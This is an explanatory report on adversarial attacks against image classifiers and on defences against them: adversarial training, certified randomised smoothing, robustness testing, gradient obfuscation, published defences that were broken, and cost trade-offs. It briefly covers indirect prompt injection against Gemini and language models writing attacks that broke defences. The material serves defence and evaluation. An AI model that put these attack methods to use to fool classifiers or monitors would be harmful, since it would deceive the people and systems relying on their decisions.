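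An auditor may examine an attacked decision without recognising the attack. If the auditor recognises it with probability q, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ. With q = 80%, the chance of catching at least one of ten attacks falls to 7.7%. The auditor may also find a wrong decision and attribute it to ordinary error. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, an audit of 1,000 decisions turns up about 50 mistakes even without an attacker. Comparing the pixels that the model received with the scanner's signed copy helps to tell attacks from ordinary errors, because any difference means that someone or something changed the pixels on the way.

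An organisation can catch more tampering by concentrating its checks on the decisions that an insider would most want to change. Suppose the insurer handles 10,000 claims a month, of which 500 are for expensive treatment, and can make 100 checks. If it spreads them evenly, it checks 1% of claims and has a 9.6% chance of examining at least one of ten attacks on expensive claims. If it instead makes 80 of the checks among the expensive claims, it covers 16% of them, and the chance rises to about 83%. The insurer still needs some random checks across all claims, because the other 9,500 get only 20 checks and an insider who knows the plan can move to cheaper claims.

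The selection must also be unpredictable, and the audit team should make it only after the system has recorded the input. An insider who knows in advance which cases the auditors will examine can avoid tampering with them. For the same reason, anyone with write access to the input path shouldn't choose the sample or supply the comparison data.

The National Academies committee also recommends monitoring deployed models for falling performance, and testing the monitors by making a model fail on purpose. Monitors are suited to detecting attacks that affect many inputs. Ten false decisions among 10,000 lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. An organisation that cannot tolerate ten false decisions has to prevent them, or have someone check every important decision before acting on it.

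### What official guidance and law ask for

NIST's main document on attacks against AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), provides a common vocabulary for attacks and defences but doesn't require any of these controls. NIST calls the guidelines voluntary and intends them to inform other standards and future practice guides. One of the attacker capabilities they define, control of the testing data, includes the ability to perturb inputs to a deployed model. An organisation can use the vocabulary to state which attackers it has considered, but must look elsewhere for rules on keys, logs or staff access.

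Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, technical measures must also prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as adversarial examples and training data poisoning. The article sets no perturbation budget, test or minimum score, so providers have to justify their own choices or follow technical standards.

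The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits an intruder better than an employee. Read narrowly, it could exclude an administrator who misuses legitimate access, although the sentence on adversarial examples doesn't specify who the attacker is. A provider that ignores insiders takes both a legal and a practical risk.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the original deadline of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The listed biometric uses exclude systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, so a bank's face check is not high-risk on that ground, even though camera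 injection is a known way to defeat one.

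## Testing and hardening the model, and whether it is worth the cost

Keys, access limits and audits cannot keep out every altered input, so security also depends on how well the model handles the ones that get through. Developers can train a model to handle them better, but robust models usually make more mistakes on unaltered inputs. An organisation therefore has to decide whether the added robustness is worth the lost accuracy.

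### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered inputs. Madry and colleagues expressed the aim as a formula in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

min over θ of the average of [max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y)], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and the average runs over the training examples. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the change δ within the budget that makes the model most wrong. The outer minimum is the developer's problem: choose weights that keep even this worst cost low. In practice the training program alternates between the two:

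1. Take a small batch of training pictures.
2. Run projected gradient descent against the current model to find a harmful change for each picture.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the cost on the altered pictures, keeping their correct labels.
4. Move on to the next batch and attack again, because the weights have changed.

With ten attack steps per batch, training takes about eleven times as much computing as usual. Madry and colleagues found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary pictures, which adds further computing. Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times the computing of ordinary training. The attack steps alone don't explain an increase that large, so most of it would have to come from larger networks, more data or longer training.

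Adversarial training that uses less computation can leave a model defenseless against stronger attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for a CIFAR-10 model trained against only the one-step fast gradient sign method. At a perturbation limit of ε = 8/255, the model classified 84.89% of unaltered pictures correctly but 0.00% under a strong set of attacks, because it had learned to resist only the one-step attack. The same training method at ε = 4/255 still gave 61.58% accuracy under attack, so a developer who tested only the smaller limit would have missed the failure.

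Even a ten-step attack may not find the maximum loss, in which case the developer minimises an underestimate of it. Madry and colleagues examined this by starting projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. They conjectured that a model that withstood this attack would withstand any other gradient-based attack. They acknowledged that a few points with much higher loss could still exist where gradient methods seldom find them.

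### Why ordinary accuracy falls

The linear "cat" model from earlier shows one reason for the loss of accuracy. For a picture of a cat, the lowest score an attacker can produce is

w·x − ε‖w‖₁.

Suppose one input value tends to be 2/255 above its overall average in pictures of cats and 2/255 below it in other pictures. This clue is faint, but a model can combine thousands like it. With a positive weight wᵢ, the clue adds wᵢ × 2/255 to the cat score of a typical cat picture. At ε = 4/255 the attacker can subtract wᵢ × 4/255, so under attack the clue counts against the right answer. Adversarial training therefore pushes the weight towards zero, and the model loses the clue on ordinary pictures too. Raff and colleagues likewise explain, in general terms, that robust models stop using weak but useful signals that an adversary can exploit.

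### Current scores

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that use either gradients or only the model's outputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 robust models on RobustBench's main leaderboards with ordinary models. The table shows the most robust model for each collection and budget, next to the most accurate ordinary model. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, CIFAR-100 has 100 and CIFAR-10 has ten.

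| Pictures and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so better ones may exist now. Even so, defenses have improved. In 2017, Madry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack. An undefended model on an early version of the leaderboard scored 94.78% on clean images and 0.00% under attack.

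Robust accuracy also counts ordinary mistakes as failures. AutoAttack succeeds on about 21% of the pictures that the leading ImageNet model classifies correctly before the attack, and the corresponding figure for CIFAR-10 is about 20%. An attacker who can choose from several genuine pictures is more likely to succeed. If each picture independently has a 62.12% chance of being classified correctly under attack, an attacker with three pictures has a 76% chance that at least one will be misclassified. The dermatologist could photograph the same mole three times, although the results for such similar pictures would probably not be independent.

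The 12.2-point gap between the two ImageNet models overstates the effect of adversarial training, because the models also differ in design. When Bunzel matched each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 7.6 on CIFAR-10 with the L∞ budget. He used a similar design for about half of the matched models, because nobody had published a score for an ordinary model of the same design. Under the same CIFAR-10 budget, the smallest gap to the best ordinary model was 4.27 points, for a system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

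A perfect score on altered CIFAR-10 pictures may be impossible. The pictures measure only 32 × 32 pixels, and altering them at ε = 8/255 apparently makes some of the original labels wrong. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), a few people and GPT-4 tried to label 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled a leading model, and each did at least 21% worse than on the unaltered versions. The study classified 727 of the altered pictures as invalid and put human performance at about 90%.

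### Randomised smoothing

A robust accuracy score measures accuracy only against the attacks tried so far, so a better attack can lower it. A certificate is a proof that no change below a given size can alter the model's answer. Randomised smoothing is the best-known way to obtain certificates for large networks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the exact guarantee it provides.

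The method takes a classifier f and builds a smoothed classifier g. To classify a picture, g makes many copies, adds fresh random noise to every value in each copy, runs f on all of them, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If f returns the top label with probability p, and p is more than one half, then g gives the same answer for every change whose Euclidean length is less than

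R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The Euclidean length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

The proof rests on the overlap between two clouds of noisy pictures, one around the original and one around the altered picture. If the change is short compared with σ, the clouds overlap so much that f cannot treat them very differently. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case. For a change of length d, the probability of the top label can fall from p to

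Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

but no lower. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, a change of length 0.5 can reduce the probability to about 91%. It can reach 50%, where the answer might flip, only when d = 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16.

That radius is small for a digital attacker who can alter the whole picture. In the 224 × 224 colour image from earlier, changing all 150,528 values by 4/255 has a Euclidean length of

4/255 × √150,528 ≈ 6.1,

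or more than five times the certified radius. Even changing every value by a single step out of 255 has a length of about 1.52, which is also outside it. Raising σ to about 2.6 would bring the 4/255 change inside the radius if p stayed at 0.99, but noise that strong would bury a picture whose values run only from 0 to 1. The certificate is more useful against concentrated changes. A length of 1.0 is enough to change one value across the full range of 255, or 1,000 values by 8 each.

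Cohen and colleagues measured how many ImageNet pictures their classifiers labelled correctly with a certificate of a given size.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These percentages are lower bounds, because a classifier may withstand larger changes than its certificate covers. Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the team estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per picture. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures this way takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. An answer without a certificate takes 0.15 seconds, using 100 copies.

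Later versions place a denoiser in front of the classifier, so an ordinary classifier can handle the noisy copies. Using a single σ also forces a compromise, because certifying larger radii requires more noise, which lowers accuracy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) chooses the noise level for each input and reports good results across different radii, using 10,000 noisy copies per certificate. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) nevertheless concludes that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people cannot notice.

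In a deployed system, the certificate applies to the picture the model receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the certified radius is 1.16 and the attacker's change was smaller than that, the unaltered picture would have received the same answer. The certificate does not show that the answer is right or that the change was small. For example, if an attacker substitutes a picture of someone else's cancerous mole, that picture can have a large certified radius.

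### How to test a model

An organisation that buys or builds a robust model needs to know what its score means. A sound test includes the following steps:

1. State the norm, the ε, the attacker's aim, what the attacker knows and where on the input path they can write.
2. Measure accuracy on unaltered inputs, for the robust model and for a good ordinary one.
3. Give the testers the weights and let them set the values the model receives. They should use attacks with many steps and several random starting points, and count an input as correct only if it survives every attack.
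4. Have them design a further attack around the defence, with full knowledge of how it works (an adaptive attack).
5. Look for signs that the defence merely hides the gradients.
6. Measure every successful change to confirm that it stays within the budget.
7. Repeat the test with larger budgets and other norms.

A model's measured accuracy depends heavily on the strength of the attack. One model in the study of one-step training kept 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of projected gradient descent but only 42.43% under AutoAttack. Accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because the testers may have missed a better attack.

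*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how a defence can hide the model's gradients, known as gradient obfuscation. The defence can break the gradient up, make it random, or make it vanish or explode. A gradient-based attack then fails because it has no usable gradient to follow, although the adversarial examples still exist.

For example, suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the model reads it. A tiny change to a value almost never affects the rounded result, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The fast gradient sign method then leaves the picture as it was, and a careless tester would report perfect robustness. An adaptive attacker ignores the rounding when calculating which way to change each value, then adds or subtracts 4 as before. Moving a value by 4 carries it across a rounding boundary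 about a quarter of the time, and each crossing changes the rounded value by 16. The average change is still 4, so the linear score shifts by about 23.6, the same as without the defence.

Several results should make a tester suspicious:

- An attack that uses only the model's outputs works better than one that uses its gradients.
- Adversarial examples from another model work better than those made on the model itself.
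- A one-step attack beats a many-step attack with the same budget.
- Accuracy stays well above chance at ε = 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1, even though that budget lets an attacker turn every picture into the same plain grey.

*Auto-ART* (2026) automates checks of this kind. One check flags a difference of more than 0.15 between white-box and black-box results. *Auto-ART* also tests with several norms to expose failures that testing with one norm would miss. Passing such checks is necessary but proves little, because each check detects only a familiar kind of failure.

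### Published defences that failed

Adaptive tests became standard because so many published defences failed them. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, they circumvented all seven. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen newer defences and broke all of them with adaptive attacks.

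On an early RobustBench leaderboard, four published defences had clean accuracies of about 89% to 94% but less than 1.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, which shows how misleading the original claims could be. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, describes this pattern as a cycle in which a defence counters particular attacks and researchers then find one it doesn't cover.

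Recent tests mostly continue the pattern. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) examines defences that alter the model's confidence scores to mislead attackers who rely on queries. These defences don't change the label, so ordinary users lose nothing. But an attacker who knew about the alteration got past even a leading defence of this type. The paper adds that researchers have done little work on adaptive attacks without access to the model, so other defences against queries may not have been seriously tested.

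Breaking defences is also becoming easier. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) had language models write the attacks, which reduced one defence's accuracy from 92.7% to 0.2% and another's from 84.6% to 0.6%. Both defences belong to a set called "Selfstudy Adversarial Robustness", which probably consists of teaching exercises. The language models did less well against other defences. Their best attack on one called Robust ECOC reduced its accuracy from 89.0% to 62.9%. These results date from early 2025, and newer language models can probably do more.

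Google's team found a similar problem with indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that a language model reads. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compares adaptive and fixed attacks in 24 combinations of attack and defence. The adaptive attack did at least as well in 16, but the fixed attack did better in the other eight, so a tester should run both and keep whichever result is worse for the defender.

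Attackers can make mistakes as well. A 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues claimed to have reduced the accuracy of one defence, which combines predictions from several versions of a picture at different resolutions, to nearly zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) argues that the study's code changed pixel values by up to about 83/255 instead of the stated 8/255. According to the note, the defence keeps meaningful robustness when the limit is enforced. This is one side of a dispute, but anyone can settle whether the changes exceeded the limit by subtracting the original pictures from the altered ones.

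The leading scores in the table above also deserve some caution. All four models use MeanSparse, a method that removes small variations in a trained network's internal features. Removing these variations can also flatten gradients, so the method needs an adaptive test. *MeanSparse* (2024) includes one, designed by the method's inventors. The adaptive attack reduced the benefit without removing it, but that test used ResNet-18, a much smaller network than the ones that lead the table.

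### Is the worst-case attacker too generous an assumption?

Eykholt and colleagues object that such tests assume direct, unrestricted access to a model isolated from the system around it. Under that assumption, defences have to be almost perfect, while attacks face much less scrutiny. Researchers also neglect measures outside the model. All 31 evasion defences listed in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, one of GARD's test tools, either filter inputs or change the model.

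Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a published insider attack. A nurse or doctor wants to look at a patient's records without permission and makes extra record requests to fool a model that detects unusual access. The attack assumes that this person knows the model completely and knows all or part of the hospital's access log. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor would see about 140 requests a week, out of an average of 82,498 in the study's data. They argue that the attack would realistically need someone from the IT staff, who could bypass the detector entirely.

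Research has shown that attackers who probe a model with queries behave very differently from ordinary users, and that simple monitoring can stop existing attacks before they succeed. This is a good reason to monitor queries, although an insider with a copy of the model doesn't need to send any.

The worst-case test is still useful for a buyer because it measures how well the model resists attack if the other protections fail. The result alone shouldn't be used to estimate how often attackers will succeed, because that also depends on how likely they are to get past those protections.

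### When a digital test covers weaker attackers

Digital tests take few resources, and a good result can also cover physical attackers, because a digital attacker can submit any input that a physical attacker can produce. Similarly, a good result against white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the model, can cover attackers who know less. Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 64% accuracy against transfer attacks, compared with 46% against the strongest white-box attack.

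The bound holds only if the physical change, measured at the model's input, stays within the tested budget. A printed patch usually exceeds a small ε. To cover patches, testers can let the digital attacker change pixels without an ε limit inside a patch-sized region anywhere in the image. This attacker is stronger than one using a real patch, because it can use colours that no printer can produce. The test still doesn't cover changes outside the region, such as glare from a mirror.

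Preprocessing can also push a perturbation past the bound. Averaging blocks of pixels never increases the largest change, but JPEG compression can. In the earlier example, it raised a pattern's strength from 32 to 48. Testers should include the preprocessing in the attack or allow for a larger ε at the model's input.

Finally, the digital attack has to be close to the strongest possible. If testers miss the best attacks and report 62% accuracy, a clever physical attacker could push accuracy below that. Only a certificate avoids this problem, and it covers only changes within its radius.

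### When a robust model pays for itself

Raff and colleagues, who consider white-box attacks impractical against most companies, offer a simple model of costs. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that attackers have altered. (This p is unrelated to the probability in the smoothing formula.) Let k be the cost of an error under attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. The calculation assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model errs on attacked inputs no more often than on others. The two models then cost the same when

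(1 − p)(1 − A) + kp = (1 − p)(1 − A + z) + kp(1 − A + z).

The left side adds the ordinary model's everyday errors to its losses from attacks. The right side does the same for the robust model. Subtracting (1 − p)(1 − A) and kp(1 − A) from both sides leaves

kpA = z(1 − p + kp),

so the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting is

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp).

For an ordinary model with 95% accuracy, the results are:

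| Share of inputs attacked (p) | Relative cost of an attacked error (k) | Tolerable loss (z) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.95 points |
| 1% | 100 | about 48 points |
| One in a million | 1 | 0.000095 points |
| One in a million | 10,000 | about 0.94 points |

The top row shows an example from Raff and colleagues, in which a robust model needs at least 94.05% accuracy. They use it to advise most companies against robust models, but they accept that k can be very large. For example, a bank loses little on a mistaken loan that is repaid, but a fraudster may move the money to a country that won't help recover it.

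When attacks are rare, the result depends almost entirely on the product kp, and few organisations know p to within a factor of ten. In the bottom row, changing p from one in a million to one in 100,000 raises the tolerable loss to 8.6 points, and changing it to one in ten million lowers the loss to about 0.1. Losing the 48 points in the second row would leave a model that is right only 47% of the time. An organisation with those costs should probably have a person check the decisions instead.

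The assumption about the robust model is too generous. The leading ImageNet model errs on 21.2% of clean pictures and 37.9% of attacked ones, even with an attacker limited to 4/255. Write r for the measured robust accuracy. The robust model then prevents a share r of the successful attacks, at the price of z extra errors on ordinary inputs, and breaks even when

kpr = (1 − p)z.

The leading robust ImageNet model is 12.2 points less accurate on unaltered inputs than the best ordinary one. If attackers alter 1% of inputs, whether the robust model is worth using depends on r, its accuracy on those inputs, and k, the cost of an error on an attacked input relative to an ordinary error. If attacks did not reduce the robust model's accuracy, r would be 78.8%, and k would have to be 15 to justify using it. With the measured r of 62.12%, the required k is only slightly higher, at 19. But if attackers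 use a larger perturbation budget or a patch that reduces r to 10%, it rises to 121. If r falls to zero, no value of k justifies the robust model.

The other assumption also favours the robust model. If attackers have only a stand-in for the target model, they might fool the ordinary model 50% of the time and the robust one 20% of the time (both rates are invented). The robust model would then prevent 30% of attacks, and k would have to be about 40.

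Training the robust model adds a further cost. If the model costs an extra £200,000 to develop and makes a million decisions before the organisation replaces it, the extra cost is 20p per decision. If an ordinary error costs £10, that is equivalent to raising the ordinary error rate by two percentage points. The calculation also treats p as fixed, although attackers may give up when the model becomes harder to fool, or switch to one of the simpler methods described earlier, in which case the organisation pays for robustness and still suffers the loss.

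Using the robust model only where attacks are likely can make it worth the cost. Suppose an insurer handles 10,000 claims a month, 500 of them for expensive treatment, and ten of those 500 contain an adversarial example. If the insurer's models had the same accuracies as the ImageNet ones, replacing the model for all claims would be worthwhile only if k were at least about 196. Among the expensive claims alone, p is 2% instead of 0.1%, so a k of just under 10 is enough. The other 9,500 claims can keep the more accurate model unless fraudsters notice and switch to cheaper claims.
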